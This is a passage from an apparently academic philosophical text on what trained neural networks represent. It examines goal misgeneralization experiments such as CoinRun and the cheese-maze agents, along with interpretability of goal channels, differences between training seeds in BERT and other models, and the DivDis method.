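Suppose a unit responds to a certain arrangement of ridges, about 50 pixels across, that occurs on elephants and on some kinds of bark. No language has a word for this arrangement, though we could describe it with a formula or invent a word for it, such as "ridgework". On a theory like Neander's, the unit's content can still be definite, because an image either contains the arrangement or doesn't, and a damaged unit that fired when the arrangement was absent would be wrong.

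Suppose that in training, ridgework appeared on every elephant and on nothing else. The new word lets us name both candidates for what the unit represents, ridgework and elephants, but it doesn't make the unit represent one rather than the other.

Florian Boge doubts that such a unit has any content. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), he defines a functional concept proxy as something in a network that plays the causal roles of a concept in one set of tasks but not in some others. A texture detector could be a proxy for *elephant*, since it plays those roles when the network classifies ordinary photographs but not when it classifies an image of a cat with an elephant's skin.

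A network may succeed by using proxies that are real regularities but for which no human has a concept. Scientists then get good predictions they do not understand, which is called the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". Unlike the shortcuts people usually worry about, these features continue to work on new data.

Boge's evidence against content comes from a network that generates pictures. When researchers switched off units associated with trees, the pictures contained fewer trees, so these units played the causal role that a concept of a tree would play in drawing trees. But other units added greyish-violet smudges to bedrooms. Boge argues that a network that treats both smudges and beds as parts of a bedroom has learned only correlations between patterns of pixels, and that those patterns represent nothing.

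The smudges are better evidence against a human-like concept of a bedroom than against all content. On Neander's theory, the unit for ridgework could have a definite content even if other units in the same network produced only smudges, because the theory does not require a unit to belong to a network of concepts like ours. To rule out such content, Boge would need an argument against the theory itself.

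## CoinRun: the coin, the wall or the right-hand side

An agent that follows the wrong cue can act skilfully for hundreds of steps and still end up in the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported the first experiments designed to show this. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities under distribution shift but appears to pursue something other than the goal it was rewarded for in training. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies, gets stuck or acts more or less at random.

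Their best-known example is a modified version of CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of a level, and the only coin is at the far right. The level ends when the character gets the coin, when it dies from touching an enemy or another obstacle, or after 1,000 time steps.

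Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that chose each action using only the current image on the screen. It received 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else, and it played 100,000 computer-generated levels over 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so getting the coin, reaching the wall and going as far right as possible always happened together.

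For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They concluded that the agent had learned to move right.

### Getting the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, because the coin may lie on its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right.

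With so many levels, the standard error of the agent's score is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the difference is probably not luck. But it doesn't show that the agent was looking for coins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one of their examples, it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it.

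A better comparison tests the same agent with the coin visible and with it hidden, which removes any difference in skill. Shah, Varma and colleagues made this comparison in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where they repeated the experiment using another training algorithm and a network with memory. They tested each agent on 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten training runs. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

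Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it less often than that, even when no training level had a misplaced coin. The coin may therefore have influenced the agent's movements, just as the core cue contributed to the two-input classifier's score even when the spurious cue outweighed it. However, the researchers counted a miss only when the agent then reached the end of the level, so deaths along the way would lower the count unless the baseline allows for them. The replication suggests that any influence of the coin was small, though it tested different agents.

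### Moving the coin during training

Varying the coin's position during training reduced the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in testing, and randomizing more levels reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position evenly across the rightmost 20% of each training level. Their agents then collected coins anywhere in a level, including the left-hand part, where no coin had appeared in training.

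In Waterbirds, by contrast, the exceptions made up 5% of the training images, and ordinary training still left a strong background effect, possibly because a large network can memorise 240 unusual photographs. If 2% of 100,000 CoinRun levels have misplaced coins, the agent sees 2,000 such levels, each from many positions. Memorising them all would be much harder than learning to recognise a coin.

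Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that Langosco and colleagues tested no share between 0 and 2%. They also prove that if the share is small enough, training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α ≤ ε, then it can produce this agent.

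With misplaced coins in 2% of levels, an agent that ignores the coin gives up at most 2% of the maximum reward. If it gets more than half of the misplaced coins by accident, it gives up less than 1%. That small difference was enough in CoinRun. In three simple maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ordinary training needed about 1% of such levels in one game and about 10% in the other two, so there is no general threshold. The theorem shows that the failure can happen but doesn't show how likely it is.

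Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the highest regret, which is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward in that level. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret where the coin is out of place, so such levels come up more often and the agent has to learn about coins. In one of the maze games, this worked when separating levels made up 1% of the total, while ordinary training needed about 10%. But the method can select only levels that the generator can produce, and it relies on the reward being correct in them. If every available level has the coin at the end, no choice of levels will separate the coin from the right-hand side.

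Armstrong and colleagues used unlabelled images instead. Without receiving any reward, their agent explored 50 levels with misplaced coins, moving mainly right and saving the images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two hypotheses, one that the reward was for reaching the right-hand end and the other that it was for getting the coin. A person then looked at two images, each scoring highly on one hypothesis, and picked the one that showed the correct goal.

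After 100,000 more steps of training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. It also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of the two hypotheses without asking anyone, got the coin in 65.42%.

Armstrong and colleagues say that their method uses no new reward information. This is true of the prudent version, but the better result depended on a person choosing the goal the designers wanted, and that choice is a small piece of information about the reward. The images showed only that the two goals could diverge. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders cannot easily check how it arrived at these two hypotheses.

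### What the actor and the critic learned

The agent in these experiments has two parts. The actor looks at the screen and chooses an action. The critic looks at the same screen and estimates the future reward, discounted for delay:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Here *s* is the current state, r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after that, and γ is 0.999. If the agent is certain to get a coin worth 10 points after 100 steps, the value is 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.0. The value should rise as the character approaches the coin, because the wait is shorter and fewer obstacles remain that could kill it.

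During training, the critic adjusts its estimate toward the reward that follows. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat it. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic. The two parts share a convolutional network that processes the image, but each has its own layers on top.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also computed how strongly each pixel affected the estimate and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though they accept that the coin may have had some effect.

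To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, the researchers made the end wall permeable, with open space beyond it. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall. An actor with the same preference would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. All 114 times the character reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

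A single training run therefore produced three candidates for the agent's goal. The reward depended on the coin, the critic's estimate depended on the end wall, and the actor's policy was to move right. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They warn that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

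An agent heading for the wall would also walk into it, so the evidence against a wall goal is that the actor went through the wall and didn't come back. But in training the level ended at the coin beside the wall, so the actor had never been past the wall and had little reason to learn to return to it. The actor and the critic also never disagreed in training, where moving right always brought the character closer to the place that the critic valued most. Their disagreement shows how each behaves in a new situation, and nothing in the training levels could have corrected either one.

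The actor and critic share a network, which makes it harder to assign contents to individual features. Suppose a feature responds to the end wall. The critic uses that feature to estimate reward, and the actor may use it to decide whether to jump. On a theory like Millikan's, the feature has two consumers, whose success may depend on different facts about the level.

### A goal or a habit?

The agent may have only a habit of pressing right and jumping when something is in the way, rather than a goal of going right. Such a habit need not represent anything. To tell a habit from a goal, Langosco and colleagues took a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. One treats the system as a device that follows a rule from inputs to actions, and the other treats it as an agent that does whatever best serves some goal.

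Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions that an observer records. The observer considers many possible reward functions R and many possible devices d, and gives each one a prior probability η. The two descriptions then predict the trajectory with probabilities

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

If the observer initially considers an agent and a device equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device). The observer can also infer the system's probable goal, because the posterior probability of each reward function is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R). Formally, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test environment and p_agent is higher on average than p_device.

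Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. A lower number in the two middle columns means the description predicts the path better.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| At random, unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
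| Straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second path is the gridworld version of running past the coin. On these figures, it is about 8 million times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The test also identifies the third path as a failure of capability.

However, Langosco and colleagues generated these paths by rule rather than taking them from trained networks, so they knew in advance which ones led to a goal. The devices could also see only what kind of square was in front of them. This ruled out a simple table listing a move for every position, which could have traced the second path exactly. Langosco and colleagues did not apply the test to the CoinRun agent itself, and they say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

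The result can depend on the prior, even when the character's actions are the same. Suppose a character walks right along a corridor of 100 squares, from one end to the other. There are four possible devices with equal priors, each repeating a different one of four moves. Only the device that repeats "right" predicts the whole walk, so p_device is 1/4. The possible goals are the 100 squares, also with equal priors. Only the last square explains why the character went all the way, so p_agent is 1/100, and the device description wins by 25 to 1. If the observer instead gives the last square a prior of 1/2, the agent description wins by 2 to 1.

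In one of their own examples, Orseau and colleagues describe an object that heads for one balloon and then turns toward another. On the measure used in the table, the device description scored 64.5 and the agent description 92.1, so the object counted as a device. When they allowed for agents that occasionally change goals, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the object counted as an agent. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for changes of goal, although *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network that pursues several goals depending on the context.

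In another example, an object moves straight ahead and turns whenever it meets a wall. Orseau and colleagues classify it as a device, though they admit it is tempting to say that it wants to avoid walls. But the only goals they considered were reaching one of four balloons, so their method could not have identified avoiding walls as the goal. Similarly, "go right" can count as the CoinRun agent's goal only if the observer includes it among the possible goals. The list for the gridworld contained only particular squares, so it would have excluded "go right".

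With a suitable list, the CoinRun agent would probably count as an agent. A rule that covered every arrangement of enemies and obstacles would be very long, while "get as far right as possible without dying" is short. The agent's lack of memory doesn't matter, because Orseau and colleagues think that even a purely reactive system can be worth describing in terms of goals. Their example is the AlphaGo network that picks Go moves without searching ahead. Its weights explain little, but it is easy to describe the network as trying to win.

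This result would still not identify a vehicle inside the network that carries the content *right*. The test measures how well an observer can predict behaviour by assuming a goal, and Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective. Shah and colleagues also state that their definition of a goal requires no internal representation of it.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different test, which doesn't require a list of possible goals. Under this test, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason for acting as it does. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. For systems whose reasons we can't inspect, Ward and colleagues ask whether the behaviour changes when someone guarantees the outcome.

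They apply this to CoinRun using the earlier experiments. The standard agent continues to the end of the level even when the coin is directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places does change its behaviour when the coin moves, so it did intend to get it. They note that a full test would be impractical because it would have to fix many combinations of outcomes. Strictly, the standard agent's result shows that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for what it did.

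Moving the coin closer also doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it. A stricter test would reward the agent whatever it did and let the game continue, but in CoinRun the level ends when the character touches the coin.

The standard agent in the example from Armstrong and colleagues went on jumping against the wall after reaching the right-hand end, and the agent of Langosco and colleagues kept going through the permeable wall. If their goal was to reach the end, achieving it didn't change their behaviour. This fits a habit of moving right, or a goal of getting as far right as possible, better than a goal of reaching the end. But an agent that has achieved its goal may have no reason to do one thing rather than another, and in training the level always stopped at that point, so the agent never learned what to do next.

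### Goals, beliefs and labels

Shah and colleagues extend goal misgeneralization to classifiers. In one of their examples, a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and they interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. Their definition allows this because it requires only that the system's behaviour amount to performing some task well. But unlike a goal such as "go right", which can only be achieved or missed, the label "wolf" is false if the picture shows a husky.

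The critic is more like a classifier, since the training algorithm compares its output with the reward that follows. When the agent reaches the end of a level and the coin isn't there, the critic gives a high estimate but no reward follows. The estimate is wrong by the standard that the designers built into the critic's training, whether the wall or something else made it high. So the critic can make a mistaken estimate in the same run in which the actor achieves its goal.

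Goals are also harder to infer from behaviour, because behaviour depends on beliefs too. An agent might run right because its goal is to be on the right, or because its goal is to get the coin and it represents coins as always being at the right-hand end. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in training. Running past a visible coin is evidence against the second only if the agent can recognise a coin that isn't next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might fail to recognise the coin in a new place, in which case the fault would lie in how it represents the level, not in its goal.

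Shah and colleagues try to exclude such cases by requiring that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. They count an agent as capable if it can do the task well after a little further training. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained needed only 100,000 extra steps, 0.05% of the original 200 million, to get noticeably more coins. This suggests that the network already had most of the abilities it needed, much as the Waterbirds networks already had features for birds. But the extra steps may have taught the agent to recognise misplaced coins, so the result doesn't show whether it could do so before the retraining.

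## Maze agents: several goals in one network, different goals across retrainings

Researchers can look inside a network to find out whether an agent that runs past its target has recognised it, and they have done this with some maze agents. Langosco and colleagues trained these agents to find a piece of cheese in computer-generated mazes. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner later ignored cheese in other places and went to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a larger region at the top right found cheese elsewhere more often, though they still tended to head for the top right unless the region was quite large.

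Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. These two goals were not quite the same in training. Heading for the top right always brought the agent near the cheese, but it still had to see the cheese to find the right square. Agents trained with the cheese confined to the top right 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 squares had little need to see it, and they did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares.

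### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square and the cheese was outside its usual region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, which is therefore the accuracy of always guessing "cheese".

They then tried to predict each outcome from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the dividing square to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were short. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, with 38% fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues more than one goal, and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

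They find the second straight-line distance especially interesting because walls block the straight line, so only the number of steps should matter to an agent that wants its reward soon. If the straight-line distance matters too, seeing cheese nearby may be what makes the agent pursue it. But predictions made without this distance were still right 81.7% of the time, and in several of the other agents it had little or no effect.

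The statistics also fit an agent with one goal. Such an agent might give each destination a score that falls with distance and go to the one with the higher score. It would then choose the cheese when the cheese is close and the corner otherwise. An agent with the single strategy of heading for the top right until it sees cheese nearby would do the same. Whether we count one goal or two depends partly on how we describe the rule, just as the CoinRun agent's goal depended on which goals the observer considered.

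### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels that become active where the cheese is. As with the features in Waterbirds networks, this does not show that the network uses the information.

To test this, they ran the network on a second maze, copied the 11 channels' activations from that run into its run on the first maze, and checked whether the most likely move at the dividing square changed. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if all the walls are different. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when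 it was in the same place.

The 11% and another test both suggest that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location. In that test, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the agent's move probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

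Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese channels. But copying these channels had more effect than copying random ones even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues admit that the result is weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese. They suggest that by choosing the channels themselves, they may have picked ones with an unusually strong influence on the agent's moves.

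They also edited the map directly by setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, in one of the 11 channels, to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

To measure this control, Mini and colleagues computed the geometric mean of the agent's step probabilities along the direct route to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With these values, the agent would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively, though it could still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways they did not find.

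In a further experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations while the agent was running. In many mazes, the agent then behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner drew the agent toward that corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

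### What the channels add to the behaviour

These experiments provide evidence beyond the agent's behaviour. If the agent passes some cheese and heads for the corner, researchers can check whether the channels marked the cheese. If they did, a lack of information does not explain why the agent passed it. The maze network also uses this information to guide its movements, so the channels pass the test that the digits-only network failed for coats and dresses.

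Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. That term may be too strong, because a mark on the map could mean *the cheese is here* or *go here*. The subtraction experiment fits the first reading, since removing the mark resembles hiding the cheese. The editing experiment fits both, since an agent that took the mark as a sign of cheese would also go there. A network this simple may use one state for both meanings. But the mark does not determine where the agent goes, because the rest of the network sometimes sends the agent to the corner instead.

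The experiments also don't show that the channels represent cheese. A channel that represented yellowish patches of a certain size would presumably respond to the cheese in the same way and have the same effects. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to change what the target looks like, not just where it is.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze, and then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. They concluded that it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

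The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels, but the agent receives a 64 × 64 version. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the image made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They think this makes the original result relatively weak.

The 89% is still hard to explain without some preference for the gem. At these rates of disappearance, an agent that took whichever object it could see, and chose at random if it saw both or neither, would take the gem 65% of the time. An agent that always took a visible gem and ignored the red line would take the gem 90% of the time, very close to the actual figure. So the agent probably did prefer the gem, but that doesn't show it was looking for yellow things.

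To identify the agents' goals, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler game. Every maze had 5 × 5 squares and no dead ends, and they redrew the lines and gems in pure colours that survived the shrinking. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes.

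They tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. When the second object was invisible, an agent heading for the first still stepped on the second by accident about 20% of the time. They therefore counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it. They also recorded how many steps the agents took, to distinguish a change of goal from a loss of skill. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and a randomly moving agent needed about 96.

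### Two colour channels

With the original textured backgrounds, most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. Agents choosing by colour should have kept going to the gem, which was still the only yellow object.

The explanation lies in how the agent receives colours. A digital image has separate red, green and blue values for each pixel, and pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. On a black background, the objects look like this to the agent:

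| Object | Red values | Green values |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

Suppose an agent found the yellow line in training by its green values. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem, because only the gem shows up in those values, and it seems to prefer colour to shape. Given a green line and a yellow gem, both show up, but only the line has the familiar shape. If the agent goes to the line, it seems to prefer shape to colour. An agent that relied on red values would show the reverse pattern.

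So "colour, not shape" was a misleading description, even though colour values did influence the choice. The original test offered only two options, and an agent relying on green could detect only the gem. The textures are not equally bright in red and green, which may explain why the gem beat the red line so consistently. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. About as many agents preferred a red line to a green one as the reverse, and many had no strong preference.

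This resembles the two-input classifier with cues of equal size, where the random starting weights alone determine which cue the network relies on. In pure yellow, red and green are equally strong and always occur together. The symmetry between them is not exact in the maze, though, because the walls and the mouse also have colours.

If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that, among the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). They had expected a closer fit. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but also preferred the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about both shape and colour.

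Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Only the red channel shows this target, so the agents should all have learned to rely on that channel. Yet when tested with a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to the line and half to the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this. Some agents may have learned to look for red without green, which would make a yellow line a poor match because yellow contains both.

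### Rare agents

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in the red, green and blue values alike, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as though they ignored blue. One agent had no colour preference and remained skilful in every test. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilful.

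With 512 agents and 22 measurements of each, a search for unusual cases is bound to find some, so "one in 512" is a poor estimate of how often a particular oddity occurs. Testing noise doesn't explain the strong preferences, though, because an agent's score over 1,000 mazes has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Someone who had trained only five or ten agents would probably have missed most of the unusual cases.

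### Retraining classifiers and language models

Langosco and colleagues reported that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek also saw a preference for the gem in repeated runs of the original game. Differences between agents appeared when Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested many of them with other colours. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrained image classifiers and language models with different seeds.

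McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took one pretrained copy of BERT, an early language model, and trained it further in 100 separate runs on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples.

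A model can often succeed at this task with a shortcut, which is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The shortcut fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues tested the models on sentences of this kind, where guessing would give 50%:

| Test | Lowest of 100 models | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
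| New MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| All pairs where word overlap misleads | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On ordinary pairs, two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. When the subject and object were swapped, one model got two thirds of the pairs right and another got none. But even the best model scored only slightly above chance on the misleading pairs as a whole, so no seed produced a model that fully avoided the shortcut. Every model failed on passive sentences, so the seed made almost no difference there.

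McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that training could equally well reach, so small accidents determine where a model ends up. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that sorting the 100 models by their scores on the word-overlap sentences gives almost the same two groups as sorting them by region of low loss. A model's region depends on its weights, so the two groups differ in more than their answers to one set of test sentences.

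Small differences between seeds are harder to interpret, because they may only reflect which models happened to suit the particular test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 trainings each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller one, the standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points, but only an estimated 0.21 points would remain on an unlimited test set. For the larger one, an estimated 2.08 of the 2.24 points would remain. Noise of this size could not produce a range from 0% to 66%.

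### Are larger models more consistent?

Complete pretraining runs appear fairly stable on standard tests. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five language models between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs whose loss had jumped during training. But seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement were 25%, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two seeds gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Some of the disagreement may come from small models guessing.

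Larger networks may differ less across retrainings. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. During training, the models first grew more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The agreement was weaker for rare tokens, so an average over all tokens may hide differences on unusual inputs, where two cues are likely to conflict.

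Much of what a model learns in pretraining can also survive later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people, in language models fine-tuned with three random seeds. The scores varied moderately between seeds, but their averages across seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the original fine-tuned models. The paper interprets this as evidence that the seed affects the outputs but changes the underlying biases little, though three seeds is a small sample for that conclusion.

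The random seed still affects how models with billions of parameters perform under distribution shift. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted speech language models to transcribe recordings. The word error rates of six seeds differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new recordings from the same source as the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. For a model with 8 billion parameters, three seeds differed by up to 0.06 points on the same-source recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice. The smaller gap on Common Voice may not be due to the model's size, since three runs tend to cover a narrower range than six. Error rates also do not show which cues the models used.

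### Training several answers on purpose

Retraining is an unreliable way to find other solutions that fit the training data, because every run may rely on the same cue. DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), instead trains several solutions at once. Its network has one set of features and two or more output layers, called heads. All the heads must fit the labelled training data, while a second term in the loss penalises related answers on unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the network. A person then labels a few images on which the heads disagree, and DivDis keeps the head that is most accurate on them.

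The second term is the mutual information between the answers of two heads,

I(ŷ₁; ŷ₂) = Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) log [p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂))],

where the sum runs over the possible pairs of answers. It is 0 if one head's answer provides no information about the other's. Take a set of bird photographs in which half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and the two are unrelated. If both heads follow the background, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if one head always gives the opposite of the other's answer, which is why Lee and colleagues do not simply reward disagreement. If one head follows the bird and the other the background, it is 0.

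They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training. With 16 labels to choose between its two heads, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two independently trained networks combined in the usual way reached 34.8%, and choosing the better one in the same way as DivDis reached only 36.0%. Both networks had presumably relied on the background, so neither was a good bird classifier. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that the data ruled out the other cue, because the training procedure may favour the same cue every time.

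DivDis can find the alternative only if the unlabelled images separate the cues, as they did in this experiment. If backgrounds still matched birds in 95% of those images, the ideal pair of heads would have a mutual information of about 0.49, so the loss would penalise it almost as much as two identical heads. If a coin and a worthless disc produce the same pixels, no unlabelled image can make two heads disagree about them.

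The method also doesn't reveal what an ordinary network had learned, because it trains a new network and lets a person choose the head that does what they wanted. On a theory that ties content to selection, that choice might affect what the head represents, because the person keeps the head for correctly classifying images on which bird and background conflict. Ordinary training on perfectly matched images doesn't select for this.

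### Differences between networks and unsettled content within one

Each network can have determinate content even if that content varies across seeds, as the imagined star networks illustrated. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides a real case, in which small language models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" Two rules fit this example: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Given "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?", while the second produces the correct "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

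On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, a model scores 100% if it always uses the main-clause rule and 0% if it always uses the first-verb rule. When 90% of the training data encouraged the main-clause rule, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, while three-layer models clustered around 70%.

The six-layer models differed from one seed to another, yet many of them followed one rule without exception. The three-layer models were more alike, but each followed the main-clause rule on only some sentences. So how much networks vary across seeds doesn't show how consistent each one is. Even a model that scores 70% may have determinate content, because it may be using a third rule that nobody has described. The maze agents similarly seemed to switch between colour and shape until Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked at red and green separately.

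Theories of content also disagree about the agents trained on the yellow line, but neither of the two views below has to treat the content as indeterminate. On a theory like Neander's, a state that responds to green values differs in content from one that responds to red values, so the seed helped determine what each agent's state was about. On a theory like Millikan's, both states are about the yellow line, because in every training maze the agent's movements succeeded only by reaching it. The seed then makes no difference to the content, and an agent that runs to a gem has made a mistake whichever values it relied on.

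## What a failure under shift can show

An agent trained on a yellow line that runs to a gem has followed some cue, and a careful experimenter can often find out which. Researchers commonly go further and say what the agent had learned to represent. For a core cue A and a spurious cue B, the reasoning goes like this:

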